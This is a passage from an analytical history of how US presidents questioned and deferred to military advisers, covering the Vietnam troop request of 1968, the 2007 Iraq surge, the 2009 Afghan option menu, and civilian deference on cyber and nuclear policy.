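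The task force's draft report of 4 March did not go as far as Clifford's doubts. It proposed sending 22,000 men and making the other 185,000 depend on events. Four days later Westmoreland welcomed the 22,000 but insisted on the rest, according to the History channel's *This Day In History*. Within the government, Clifford kept arguing against the larger increase. On 31 March Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam, offered talks and announced that he would not run again. He sent about 13,000 more troops. According to a broadcast by the ABC reporter Bill Downs, reproduced in Downs (2017), Clifford called up 24,500 reservists on 11 April, though some newspapers had predicted 200,000.

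Clifford's review was only one reason for the change. Newspapers had revealed the request for 206,000 men, Johnson had done badly in the first primary election, and in late March most of a group of elder statesmen who had backed the war told him to start getting out. The review stopped a large escalation but did not settle how to leave, and the war went on for Americans until 1973.

Johnson had asked Wheeler some of the same questions in July 1965, including whether the enemy would match an American increase. Wheeler gave him a guess and a confident phrase, and Johnson went ahead. Clifford questioned the chiefs for days, much as Churchill had questioned Brooke over VICTOR, and he treated "nobody knows" as a reason to refuse the request. He also had evidence that no adviser had in 1965, because three years of fighting had tested the officers' theory that enough American troops would make the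 enemy give up, and the enemy had just attacked Saigon.

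## What happened when Bush stopped deferring to his commanders in Iraq?

Clark Clifford's questions in 1968 helped persuade Johnson to send fewer troops to Vietnam than his generals had asked for. In 2006 President George W. Bush's staff asked similar questions about Iraq, where American forces had also been fighting for about three years, and Bush sent more troops than his commanders there wanted.

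Until then Bush had left troop numbers to the officers in charge, at least in public. "General Casey will make the decisions as to how many troops we have there," he said in July 2006, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Troop surge in Iraq*. General George Casey had commanded the coalition forces in Iraq since 2004. His superior, General John Abizaid, ran American operations across the Middle East from Tampa, Florida. According to an essay on History News Network, Bush believed that the generals in Baghdad and Tampa knew best, and he adopted concepts that others had developed.

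OODA Loop (2007) reported that some experienced military people suspected Bush's deference to his commanders was a dodge. They thought the Pentagon's civilians wanted to fight the war cheaply and that officers knew better than to ask for more troops. Before the war, General Eric Shinseki, then head of the army, had estimated that an occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and civilians had publicly rejected his estimate. If the suspicion was right, Bush was deferring to advice that his secretary of defense had shaped.

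But Casey and Abizaid had their own reasons for keeping the force small. They thought that many Iraqis resented foreign troops, and that Iraqi politicians would put off hard choices as long as Americans did the fighting. They planned to train Iraqi soldiers and police and hand the war over to them, a plan Bush summarized as "As they stand up, we will stand down."

By December 2006 the Iraqi forces numbered about 323,000, according to *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012). Washington could not tell from this count whether the men would fight, or on which side. General James Mattis, a marine commander quoted in Hoffman and Crowther's *Strategic Assessment and Adaptation*, recalled that his men had a checklist of 77 questions for each Iraqi police station. One of the stations with the most favorable answers joined the enemy when serious fighting broke out.

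In February 2006 al-Qaeda in Iraq, a Sunni extremist group, bombed a Shiite shrine in Samarra. Civil war soon broke out between Sunni Arabs, who had dominated Iraq until the invasion, and the Shiite majority. By August more than 1,500 civilians were dying each month, and by late fall the Americans were losing almost 100 dead and 700 wounded a month. Twice that year Casey sent troops to clear insurgents from Baghdad. An officer who later joined a Pentagon review told Musings on Iraq that the troops searched buildings and seized weapons, but that too few stayed to hold the cleared areas, so the insurgents returned.

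### Who questioned the strategy?

Some of Bush's aides had hoped that a meeting at Camp David in June would start a major review. It did not, according to The New York Times' *Troop 'Surge' Took Place Amid Doubt and Debate* (2008), so the National Security Council staff began their own critique over the summer. By October, staff members Meghan O'Sullivan, Brett McGurk and Peter Feaver (the scholar of the principal–agent model) had written a paper that raised the prospect of sending more troops.

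Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, and his deputy, J. D. Crouch, also wanted a separate opinion from William Luti, a former navy officer on the staff. According to Hudson Institute's *White House Warriors Review*, Hadley asked him, "If you had a clean sheet of paper, what would you do?" Luti needed to know how many brigades the army could still send, and only the army could tell him, so he contacted its staff. He concluded that up to five brigades, or 20,000 to 25,000 soldiers, were available.

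Several other groups were also reviewing the strategy. The chiefs had called in a "council of colonels" to discuss the wider war on terrorism, and it came to focus on Iraq. The State and Defense Departments conducted their own reviews, and a task force from several agencies began meeting in mid-November. At the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, the military historian Frederick Kagan and the retired general Jack Keane, once the army's second-ranking officer, produced a plan to send at least 30,000 more combat troops for about 18 months. Nobody had organized this much rethinking of the strategy before the invasion, though a second team of Pentagon analysts had reexamined the intelligence on Iraq.

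The commanders in Iraq opposed sending more troops. On 15 November Abizaid told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had met Casey, the corps commander and every divisional commander and asked whether more American troops would add considerably to their chances of success, and that they had all said no (quoted in Common Dreams, 2015). Abizaid believed more Americans would keep the Iraqis from taking responsibility for their own future. According to Common Dreams' *Afghan Lessons from the Iraq War* (2009), Zalmay Khalilzad, the ambassador in Baghdad, also warned Washington in a classified cable that more forces would make the policy less sustainable.

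Military advice is rarely so unanimous, and these officers knew their own units better than anyone in Washington did. But they had answered as a group, in front of Casey, whose strategy they were judging. They were also assessing what extra troops would add to his plan for handing the war over, whereas Kagan and Keane wanted the troops to protect the people of Baghdad. An officer could reasonably think that more troops would be wasted on Casey's plan but useful in theirs.

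Casey eventually offered to accept one or two more brigades. O'Sullivan asked for the opinion of General David Petraeus, who had served two tours in Iraq and was overseeing a new army and marine manual on fighting insurgents. He told her the extra brigades would not be enough, and she passed this on to Hadley and Crouch. On 11 December Bush also met several outside experts, including Eliot Cohen. According to an account on Weapons and Warfare, Cohen told Bush that generals had to be competent as well as good men, and that nobody had removed one for ineffectiveness during the war.

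It is unclear how much these reviews influenced Bush. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Bush Decided on the Surge*, he was already "quietly but solidly pro-surge" when the formal review began in October. Johnson had likewise listened to a debate in July 1965 about troops he had apparently already approved. ISSF's *Roundtable XXII-7*, a discussion among scholars, raises the possibility that Bush's aides were taking their cues from him when they seemed to be acting on their own. The staff work still gave him a specific alternative with a set number of brigades, which he had lacked in the summer.

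### What Bush offered the chiefs

On 13 December Bush met the Joint Chiefs in the Tank, their secure conference room at the Pentagon. He could have ordered the reinforcement, but he tried to persuade them. The chiefs feared that more and longer tours would wear out the army and the Marine Corps and leave few troops for a crisis elsewhere. They also doubted that the Iraqi government and America's civilian agencies would do their share. Bush argued that losing the war would harm the army more than the extra tours would, and he offered to enlarge both services. In January the administration proposed adding 92,000 soldiers and marines over five years. Payne (2023) calls such bargaining horse-trading.

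The chiefs and the field commanders had different objections. The chiefs had to supply forces for the whole world, and a larger army would ease that problem, though not for some time. But enlarging the army didn't address Abizaid's argument that more Americans would make the Iraqis more dependent. Bush replaced the commanders without ever persuading them on that point.

On 10 January 2007 Bush announced the reinforcement, soon known as the surge, and a new commander, Petraeus. Casey became head of the army, and Abizaid retired. Robert Gates had already replaced Donald Rumsfeld as secretary of defense. Five army brigades went mainly to the Baghdad area, and a smaller force went to Anbar, a largely Sunni province in the west. The Middle East Forum's *Assessing the Surge in Iraq* notes that this broadly followed the American Enterprise Institute's plan. The announced total was 21,500 troops,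 but it had grown to more than 28,800 by mid-March, according to Quaker's Colonel's *When a Surge Strikes a Slippery Slope* (2007).

Petraeus also changed what the troops did. Under Casey, many units had lived on large fortified bases and patrolled in vehicles. Petraeus moved them to small posts among the population, had them patrol on foot and made protecting Iraqi civilians their job. Some colonels had already tried this on their own, including H. R. McMaster, the historian of the Vietnam escalation, who did so in the town of Tal Afar in 2005.

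In *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, Owens writes that the uniformed military opposed the surge and then worked to undermine it. This was true of some senior officers, but others had made the surge possible. The army staff helped Luti count the brigades, a retired general promoted the plan, and officers had written the manual and tested the methods. Snyder's *Political Generals in Irregular War* (2009) concluded that operational commanders were deeply involved in the decision and that their involvement was not sinister. Bush had to decide which officers to believe, and he overruled some with the help of others.

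### Should Bush simply have given the order?

Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, used the surge to test the views of professional supremacists such as Desch and civilian supremacists such as Cohen. If Bush had followed the professional supremacists, he argues, there would have been no surge, because the key commanders advised against it. If Bush had strictly followed the civilian supremacists, the generals might have revolted, and political support for the surge at home would have collapsed. Bush instead made the decision himself while persuading the military to go along, which worked better than either approach would have.

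As a civilian supremacist, Feaver was conceding a point to the other side. But he had helped to prepare the decision he was judging, and his own paper had played a part in the process, so he had reasons to think well of it. His inside knowledge makes the account more informative but harder for outsiders to check, and he relied partly on interviews with people he does not name.

Feaver's point about the professional supremacists is well supported, since Abizaid stated his opposition when the Senate questioned him. The revolt of the generals is a guess about what might have happened, but a plausible one. Bush's party had just lost both houses of Congress, and opponents of the war would have made good use of public dissent from the chiefs. Feaver had also seen what open conflict with the military could do to a White House. In the Miller Center's *Interview with Peter Feaver* (2019), he recalls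 working for President Bill Clinton in the year after a bitter dispute over gay service members. Clinton's staff had fewer open fights with officers by then, but only because they asked the military for less or deferred sooner.

Persuasion took time, though. If Bush had made up his mind by October, he waited about three months to announce a decision while almost 100 Americans and far more Iraqis were dying each month. Some of that time went into working out the plan, and it is hard to say how much time he could have saved by giving an order.

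In *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (Betts, Desch and Feaver, 2011), Richard Betts and Michael Desch each replied to the article. The surge is an awkward case for Desch's rule that civilians should give officers due deference on tactics and operations, because the officers with the best claim to deference wanted to continue a plan that was failing. Desch's defenders can answer that reinforcing a war is a strategic decision, which the rule leaves to civilians, or that Bush was belatedly correcting the small force Rumsfeld had pressed for in 2003. The first answer is reasonable, but it makes the rule less useful, because Casey's case against more troops rested on operational judgment.

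Betts and Leslie Gelb had argued that presidents kept fighting in Vietnam despite poor odds because they feared defeat. Bush was equally determined not to lose, which suggests another reason to doubt how much the process mattered. Careful questioning may have affected how he escalated, but his own view of defeat ruled out leaving.

### Why did the violence fall?

For several months the surge seemed to be failing. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Surge in Iraq and What's Ahead* (2009), the journalist Thomas Ricks writes that 70 American soldiers and marines died in action in February 2007 and 120 in May. Petraeus later called that spring a "horrific nightmare." Then the violence dropped. Twenty-three Americans died in December, and civilian deaths had fallen from more than 1,700 in May to about 500.

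The surge coincided with the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The Awakening began in Anbar in the fall of 2006, before Bush announced the surge. The Americans paid each fighter about $300 a month, and by the end of 2007 these "Sons of Iraq" numbered about 100,000. Many of them had recently fought the Americans, and they knew where their former allies lived and hid their bombs.

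Biddle and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the troops and the Awakening, using military records of 193,264 violent incidents from 2004 to 2008 and interviews with 70 officers who had served in the campaign. They found that Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times before the surge and failed each time. In late 2005, for example, seventeen tribal elders in Anbar formed a council against al-Qaeda and sent their men to join the police. The Americans took the recruits but did not protect the leaders. By the end of January 2006, al-Qaeda had bombed a recruiting drive, killing seventy people, and killed almost half the elders. The council then disbanded. Biddle and colleagues argue that the later movement survived and spread because the surge brought enough troops, using the right methods, to defend it.

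"Testing the Surge" examines whether the troops could have succeeded alone by comparing trends in violence in 38 areas during the three months before and after the Sons of Iraq formed there. On average, violence fell each month by 2.5 percent of the area's peak level before the local group appeared and by 5.8 percent afterward. The decline sped up in 24 of the 38 areas, and only three areas clearly supported the view that the surge had worked by itself. The paper estimates that at the earlier pace, surge-sized forces could have needed more than three years to reach the same level of calm.

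The averages are stronger evidence than the count of areas. If the Sons of Iraq had made no difference and each area had an even chance of going either way, 24 or more would have come out this way about 7 percent of the time. The study also reports that violence fell afterward in all 19 areas where it was still rising when the groups formed. But violence was about to fall across most of Iraq, so many of those areas would probably have turned around anyway.

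Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, point out that the sample has no areas where the Sons of Iraq never formed to compare with the 38 where they did. They say violence was already falling in eight of the 24 areas that support the thesis. They give more credit for the decline to the Shiite leader Muqtada al-Sadr, whose militia had driven many Sunnis out of Baghdad and who declared a cease-fire in late August 2007. Recorded Iraqi deaths fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September. The share of Iraqis who said security in the country had worsened over the previous six months fell from 61 percent in a survey taken a week before the cease-fire to 26 percent by March 2008.

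The cease-fire probably mattered a lot, but it cannot explain why the military's count of incidents began to fall in May. The cease-fire may itself have been partly a result of the surge. Biddle and colleagues argue that once Sunni insurgents had changed sides, Shiites had less need of al-Sadr's militia for protection, and American brigades were free to fight it.

In the same exchange, Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who both worked in Anbar during the surge, accept that the Sunnis needed American help but deny that they needed more American troops. When a tribe turned on al-Qaeda around the border town of al-Qaim in 2005, a single marine battalion was enough to support it. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, find that violence had generally peaked before Bush even announced the surge. That is hard to reconcile with the number of Americans killed in the spring of 2007,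 although violence began to fall at different times in different places.

Lindsay and Long's argument is more serious for judging Bush's decision, because the extra troops and new methods arrived together and the data do not separate their effects. Bush might have achieved much of the same result without sending five more brigades, by ordering Casey to work with the tribes and protect civilians. But protecting the tribes in one province was a smaller job than extending the method across Baghdad and central Iraq, where Casey's earlier operations had failed because he had too few troops to hold the ground.

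### How much credit does the method deserve?

Bush could not have known in December 2006 how many insurgents would change sides, since most of the Sons of Iraq joined after April 2007. Al-Sadr's cease-fire also surprised American and British commanders. The generals who told Abizaid that extra troops would not add considerably to their chances were wrong about what happened. But if Biddle and colleagues are right that the surge would have been far too slow without the Awakening, the generals were perhaps right about what the troops could have done alone.

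Casey's plan might also have worked better than his critics suggest. In an online debate over Feaver's article, Gian Gentile, an army officer and historian who had commanded a squadron in Iraq, argued that Casey and Petraeus had fought the war in much the same way. In his last guidance, in January 2007, Casey told his troops to protect the population. Gentile thought that with two more brigades, Casey could have achieved the same results as Petraeus. Another participant replied that Casey wrote this guidance after losing the argument, to carry out what Bush had just decided. The timing supports this reply, since Casey's headquarters had been planning to reduce the American force until late 2006.

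The lower violence was also meant to serve a political purpose. Luti had titled his October briefing "Changing the Dynamics: Surge and Fight, Create Breathing Space and Then Accelerate the Transition." The breathing space lasted for several years, but Sunni leaders never came to trust the Shiite-led government. In 2014, less than three years after the last American troops left, the Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul as much of the Iraqi army there fled. Abizaid had worried that Iraqi leaders would use American protection to avoid settling their differences, and later events supported him on that point more than those of 2007 had.

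The ISSF roundtable asks whether the surge might lead people to overrate bold decisions made against the collective wisdom. The danger is real, because Bush's way of questioning his commanders could also have produced a bad decision. When O'Sullivan asked Petraeus about Casey's plan, she got a second military opinion from an officer who understood the war but would soon have Casey's job. A president who already knows what he wants to do can usually find a general who agrees with him. Bush's staff did better in one respect, because they had spent the summer working out why the existing plan was failing before they looked for officers who favored another.

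## Can the military decide by choosing the options?

When Bush took the chiefs an alternative to his commanders' plan for Iraq, his own staff had already worked it out. In the fall of 2009, President Barack Obama asked the military for alternatives in Afghanistan and complained that he was getting only one. An option menu is the set of courses of action that advisers put before a leader. A president who chooses from one makes the final decision, but the advisers have largely settled the choices. In the economists' models, a leader did well by setting limits and letting the adviser choose within them. An option menu can reverse these roles, so that the adviser sets the limits.

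### How a menu steers a choice

An adviser can put the favored option between two that nobody would pick. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) traces this trick back to Vietnam, where, according to Gelb and Betts, policy papers offered humiliating defeat, total war and something in between, usually a modest increase. The trick works best on leaders who don't know what a reasonable number is and take the range as a clue, and less well on people who have seen it before. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, used it when he presented his review of the Afghan war in early 2009, and Obama's advisers recognized it as a stunt.

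Gaps between the options can matter more than the extremes. Suppose a president would ideally send 30,000 troops but can choose only 10,000, 40,000 or 80,000. The president would choose 40,000, which is the closest option to any ideal number between 25,000 and 60,000. Removing the 80,000 option would not change this president's choice, but adding an option of 25,000 would.

All the options may also share one strategy, which leaves the president to decide how many troops to send but not what they should do. And if the public learns which option the commander favors, rejecting it does the president more political damage. Obama faced versions of all these problems in 2009, though the military did not create all of them on purpose.

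### How McChrystal's staff calculated the request

In May 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates replaced the commander in Afghanistan with General Stanley McChrystal, who had led special operations forces. Gates told him to take 60 days and report what he needed. Brand (2013), in *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign*, reconstructs the staff work from interviews with the planners. McChrystal told Brand, the command's historian, that neither he nor his deputy had expected to ask for more troops.

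The planners began with the army's counterinsurgency manual, which recommends 20 to 25 soldiers and police for every 1,000 civilians. Estimates of the Afghan population ran from 24 to 33 million, and the planners used the lowest so that nobody could accuse them of inflating the request. At 20 per 1,000, Afghanistan needed 480,000 soldiers and police. It had about 200,000, including foreigners, and no one could supply the other 280,000 within a year.

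They therefore ranked every district by its importance and the strength of its insurgency, and assigned fewer troops to quiet or remote places. By this method, a total of 328,000 troops carried a medium risk of failure and 235,000 a high risk. Even the high-risk level required about 35,000 more troops. Separately, the regional commanders, whom the staff had told to ask for the bare minimum, wanted four or five brigades.

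Afghanistan could absorb only about one new brigade every three months, and McChrystal expected to have 12 to 18 months to show progress. So four or five brigades was also about the most that could arrive in time to help. Four brigades came to roughly 32,000 troops. The staff added 11,000 trainers, aircrews, engineers and other supporting troops, for a total of about 43,000.

McChrystal was pleased that the different methods gave similar answers, but the methods weren't fully independent, because the regional commanders knew how tight the limits were. The request would have brought the total to about 243,000, or 10 per 1,000 people, half the ratio the planners started from. Their model rated an increase of 35,000 as high risk, and they used their own judgment to rate 43,000 as medium. The ratio was also uncertain. In one study they consulted, successful operations ranged from 5 troops per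 1,000 people in occupied Japan to 21 in Kosovo, and they cited Kosovo. Japan had no insurgency, but Kosovo was a peacekeeping mission, so it wasn't an obvious match either. The staff did work out troop numbers from the tasks, but the final figure depended at least as much on how fast brigades could arrive.

In August the staff had six options, including one with a single combat brigade, which the lead planner doubted would be enough. McChrystal consulted General David Petraeus, who now oversaw both wars from Central Command, and cut the list to three. The smallest option was to send only the 11,000 trainers and supporting troops, and the middle one was the 43,000 troops McChrystal recommended. Petraeus suggested the largest, with eight brigades, because the staff had been calling the four-brigade plan "fully resourced" when it fell far short of 480,000.

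Almost none of the planners expected Obama to send eight brigades, but they did not think it was their job to leave out a legitimate option for political reasons. That is a reasonable argument, but the two larger plans were identical for the first year, so Obama did not need to choose between them in 2009. Dropping the single-brigade option also left no option between 11,000 and 43,000 troops. An official who took part in the review later called the smallest and largest options "throwaways," according to The Gazette's *In review of Afghan strategy, Obama held out for faster surge*.

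### Which options reached the president?

McChrystal sent Washington his assessment of the war on 30 August. He wrote that he needed more forces but gave no numbers, because Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had advised him to submit those separately. Someone leaked the assessment to the journalist Bob Woodward, and on 21 September the *Washington Post* reported McChrystal's warning that without more troops the war would probably end in failure.

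Brand shows that McChrystal tried hard to keep the troop request itself secret. He had outside specialists sign nondisclosure statements, and his staff printed only five copies, each worded slightly differently so that they could trace a leak. The approximate numbers were in the press by early October anyway. On 1 October, after a speech in London, someone asked McChrystal whether he could support a narrower counterterrorism mission, which Obama was still considering, and he said no.

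Opponents of the request benefited from leaks too. Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul, wrote a cable doubting that President Hamid Karzai was a suitable partner, and it reached the press. Hoffman and Crowther do not think the officers' public statements were a deliberate campaign, but find that the statements affected how candidly officials spoke in the review.

The main proposals differed in size and purpose. Accounts of McChrystal's smallest and largest options vary by a few thousand troops.

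| Proposal | Additional US troops | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's plan | None | Attack al-Qaeda with drones and special forces |
| McChrystal's smallest option | 8,500–11,000 | Train and support Afghan forces |
| Cartwright's hybrid | 20,000–25,000 | Protect the population, with fewer offensives |
| McChrystal's recommendation | 40,000–43,000 | Protect main population centers in the south and east |
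| McChrystal's largest option | 80,000–85,000 | Extend that protection to the north and west |

Vice President Joe Biden argued that the United States was at war with al-Qaeda, not the Taliban, and could fight it with far fewer troops. Hoffman and Crowther object that closing bases would have cut off much of the intelligence that drone strikes and raids depended on. The National Security Council asked McChrystal's staff to examine Biden's idea, and they advised against it. McChrystal had run such raids for years and was well qualified to judge them, but his staff was assessing a rival to its own plan.

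The hybrid option came from General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Mullen and the field commanders did not want the National Security Council to see it, because it did not match their idea of counterinsurgency. Mullen and Petraeus then arranged a war game to compare 20,000 troops with 40,000. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) reports that other military advisers urged the council to boycott the game because they thought its result was already decided.

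On 30 October Obama met the chiefs and told them, "I have one option that was framed as three options." He wanted three real ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama asks military for options* reported that some of the alternatives he requested would involve fewer than 40,000 troops.

By 11 November Obama had four options, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options*. Three would have added 40,000, 34,000 and fewer than 20,000 troops respectively. The fourth relied more on drone strikes and special forces and did less to protect the population. But all four kept some elements of counterinsurgency, and the 34,000-troop option would have let McChrystal carry out almost everything he planned.

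### What Obama changed

In late October Obama had studied a schedule that brought in 40,000 troops between March 2010 and the summer of 2011. He asked why they couldn't get there sooner if the situation was as dire as McChrystal said. On 10 November, at a rehearsal for the next day's meeting, military planners left out the charts that showed when troops would arrive and leave. Biden heard about it and made sure Obama would see the charts.

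Obama looked at the charts on 11 November and said he didn't know how anyone could describe this as a surge. He wanted troops to go in quickly and start leaving by a fixed date. Woodward wrote, in an account reprinted by HuffPost, that Obama erupted, while participants who spoke to The Gazette remembered him as annoyed. One of the charts, labeled Option 2A, showed a slow withdrawal starting in July 2011, a date Obama later adopted.

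The military then proposed a faster schedule. On 23 November Cartwright argued that the number of troops mattered less than how quickly they arrived and left, and that a deadline might make Karzai act with more urgency. Six days later Obama gathered his senior advisers and told them he would send 30,000 more troops by the summer of 2010 and begin bringing troops home in July 2011. He asked each adviser for support, and all agreed. Gates had secured permission to send up to 3,000 more troops if needed, and wording that tied the pace of withdrawal to conditions in Afghanistan.

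The last of the 30,000 troops arrived by September 2010. Sending three brigades in about nine months matched the planners' original estimate of one every three months, so most of the gain in speed seems to have come from starting earlier and sending fewer troops.

Choosing a number between the prepared options also caused problems. Three brigades and their support troops did not fit within 30,000, so the planners had to free about 2,000 places by trimming the force already there. One planner told Brand that two brigades would have fit easily, and three would have been possible with 35,000.

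### Why officers want a goal first

Janine Davidson, a political scientist who had worked at the Pentagon, thinks quarrels like this one have more to do with how each side learns to make decisions than with personalities. Davidson (2013), in *Civil‐Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, argues that military planning assumes guidance that presidents are not ready to give. Officers expect the president to state a goal before they work out how to achieve it, but a president wants to know what is possible, and at what cost and risk, before committing to one. General Martin Dempsey, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2011, likewise told Hooker and Collins (2015), in *From the Chairman*, that elected officials ask for options first and then "reverse-engineer objectives," while officers do the opposite.

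The officers have practical reasons. A force that has to hold towns needs different units from one that raids al-Qaeda camps. Planners need weeks to identify the units, arrange to move and supply them, and work out which other regions will lose troops. Davidson and colleagues explain that planners short of time usually work out one course of action in detail and add rougher "high" and "low" versions. A menu like McChrystal's can therefore result without any attempt to manipulate the president. Dempsey said that officers typically prepare a high-risk, a medium-risk and a low-risk option, and pick the medium one.

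Misunderstanding about the goal was part of the trouble in 2009. On 8 October McChrystal showed Obama's advisers a slide that gave his mission as "Defeat the Taliban. Secure the Population." One of them asked whether he really thought that was his mission, and Gates said it would mean an open-ended commitment. McChrystal replied that it was in his orders. The National Security Council's staff had written those orders, and James Jones, the national security adviser, had signed them. The next day Obama acknowledged that the government had given McChrystal this mission. He and his advisers then narrowed the goal to reversing the Taliban's momentum and keeping them from overthrowing the government.

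Davidson's account explains well why McChrystal's three options served a single strategy. It explains less well why Mullen resisted showing the council Cartwright's option, which already existed. It also doesn't fully explain why the request for 40,000 troops remained under consideration after the goal had been narrowed. If planners derive troop numbers from tasks, a smaller task should lead to a new number. McChrystal's staff could have answered that the request was already far below what the original task required, but that would mean the number was never as closely tied to the goal as the method suggested.

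Rough estimates for several different goals would help a president more than three versions of one plan that differ only in size. In 2013 Dempsey sent the Senate a short letter on the war in Syria that set out five military options, each with its own goal, costs and risks. But the letter drew on two years of planning, and Davidson and colleagues think officers will hesitate to offer quicker estimates unless the planning process changes enough to make those estimates reliable.

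### Did the generals box Obama in?

Obama thought military leaders were trying to decide the Afghanistan strategy by choosing his options. *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward, 2010) reports that he told aides they were "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted." Leon Panetta, the CIA director, thought a Democratic president could not reject military advice after asking for it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010). The final troop total also supports Obama's complaint, because he approved 30,000 troops and asked allies for at least 5,000 more, which brought the total close to McChrystal's request.

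Much of this evidence comes from *Obama's Wars* (Woodward, 2010). Woodward interviewed Obama for the book, and the president had reason to portray an unpopular escalation as something his generals had pressed on him. Obama also got much of what he wanted. He sent about a quarter fewer American troops than the 40,000 under discussion, got them there up to a year sooner, narrowed their mission and announced a withdrawal date that military officials did not want. Some reports suggest that commanders expected him to extend that date once they could show progress, which would make it a weaker victory than it looked.

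Obama had also limited his own choices. Soon after taking office he sent 21,000 troops, fewer than the 30,000 the military wanted. In March 2009 he warned publicly that if the Afghan government fell to the Taliban, the country would again become a base for terrorists. Hoffman and Crowther report that the National Security Council had not closely examined the troop increase that went with this policy. In the fall Obama himself ruled out withdrawal. These decisions made it hard for him to refuse more troops once McChrystal reported that the war was going badly.

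The menu of options seems to have influenced the strategy more than it influenced the size or length of the commitment. Obama bargained over how many troops to send and when they would arrive and leave, but he kept McChrystal's basic method of protecting the population until Karzai's government was strong enough to take over. Eikenberry had challenged the assumption that Karzai would be a reliable partner, and a smaller or faster version of the same plan did not address his objection.

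Bargaining over numbers can also make later advice less honest. In Rosa Brooks's *Obama vs. the Generals* (2013), a former White House official says that officers who need 50,000 troops and expect the White House to halve every request will ask for 100,000. The general in the economists' example exaggerated for the same reason. McChrystal's planners do not appear to have inflated their request, since they chose the lowest population estimate, but officers who watched Obama cut it may have been tempted to ask for more next time.

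## Do civilians who have other experts still defer?

In the Afghan review, Obama depended on the military for most of his options. Giving presidents other experts will fix this only if they defer because they lack information. In *Principals with Agency* (2022), Alice Hunt Friend and Sharon Weiner, who had both worked on defense in government, tested whether they do by comparing three fields. In special operations, the military held almost all the knowledge. In cyber operations and nuclear weapons, civilians had other credible sources. If presidents defer because they can't get information elsewhere, they should have deferred less on cyber and nuclear policy. But in all three fields policy ended up where the military wanted it, and Friend and Weiner conclude that civilians defer by choice.

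### Special operations

In the early 1980s most senior officers thought special forces existed to help conventional armies, and so did Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense. A small group of officers wanted an independent force to fight terrorists and small wars. Noel Koch, a civilian in Weinberger's department, took up their cause after his military assistant, a Special Forces colonel, persuaded him. Koch expected the military to dismiss a civilian's arguments, so he recruited a panel of retired generals and admirals to support him.

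In the 1983 invasion of Grenada, special operators made up 68 percent of the Americans killed in action. Congress wanted to know why, and it responded by creating a separate Special Operations Command, with many of the ideas coming from active and retired special operators. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected to the command, and Reagan did not support it. After the attacks of September 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who knew little about these forces, came to share their view that their job was to hunt terrorists. The CIA was the only other source of similar expertise. Special operators put people in every intelligence headquarters they could and carried out so many raids that they dominated what policymakers heard about the fighting.

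Special operations are an odd example of deference to the military, because the military was divided. Congress sided with a minority of officers against most of their superiors and the secretary of defense. Rumsfeld had no settled view to give up. But Friend and Weiner use special operations only as a baseline, and their argument depends more on the other two fields.

### Cyber operations

Civilian leaders have always had advisers outside the military on computer networks. Private companies developed much of the technology and owned most of the systems at risk, and the Department of Homeland Security led the government's work to protect them. George W. Bush's 2003 cyberspace strategy was about defense, and used the word "vulnerability" or its plural more than 100 times. But in 2006 the Joint Chiefs' staff produced a strategy that treated cyberspace as a place to fight, like land, sea and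 air, and stressed the advantages of attacking.

In 2008 spying software got into classified systems at an American base in the Middle East, and officers lobbied for a cyber command. Robert Gates placed the new command alongside the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and intercepts communications, and put one officer in charge of both. In the summer of 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at Iranian nuclear sites. The United States has never accepted responsibility, but many investigators attribute the attack to it. According to press reports from Obama's first term, the Justice Department, the State Department and the CIA resisted military action in cyberspace.

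The evidence that Obama deferred is thin, partly because most of the debate is still secret, as Friend and Weiner acknowledge. They infer what presidents wanted from public strategies, but a president planning a covert attack has good reason to publish a strategy about defense. Stuxnet struck within months of Obama's inauguration, so work on it had presumably begun under Bush. Because Gates was still setting up the command then, its growing influence can hardly explain Stuxnet, though it might explain later attacks on the Islamic State. Foreign governments were also becoming more aggressive online, which could have changed a president's mind without any pressure from officers.

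### Obama's nuclear reviews

The nuclear case is stronger because Obama's preference was public and lasting. In Prague in April 2009 he called for a world without nuclear weapons, and he tried three times to turn that goal into policy.

The first attempt was the Nuclear Posture Review of 2010. Obama, Joe Biden and Jim Miller, the Pentagon official who led the review, leaned toward promising never to use nuclear weapons first, or declaring that the weapons' sole purpose was to answer a nuclear attack. Obama rejected an early draft as too traditional, and Miller, whose doctoral dissertation was about deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, took over the writing. Gates, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces, opposed both ideas because they thought such a promise would worry allies and reduce flexibility. Obama himself then suggested calling deterrence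 of nuclear attack the weapons' "fundamental role," a compromise that left room for other roles. He did get a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none and were honoring the nonproliferation treaty.

In November 2011 Obama ordered a review of the rules for choosing nuclear targets. Having learned from the Afghan review, his staff gave officers specific numbers of weapons and asked what each would mean for targeting, instead of asking them for options. The chiefs' staff was reluctant, but the military's own analysis eventually showed that with revised guidelines it could cover every necessary target with fewer than the 1,550 warheads allowed by the New START treaty with Russia.

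The questions had worked, but the policy did not change. General Robert Kehler, Chilton's successor, and the service chiefs said they would publicly endorse cuts only if Russia made similar ones, and Obama made no cuts. Friend and Weiner cite the journalist Fred Kaplan, who found that Obama feared losing the chiefs' support for other changes he wanted. The chiefs' condition was reasonable, since a country that has already cut its arsenal has less to bargain with. But that is a diplomatic judgment, and a president has a better claim to make it than a general.

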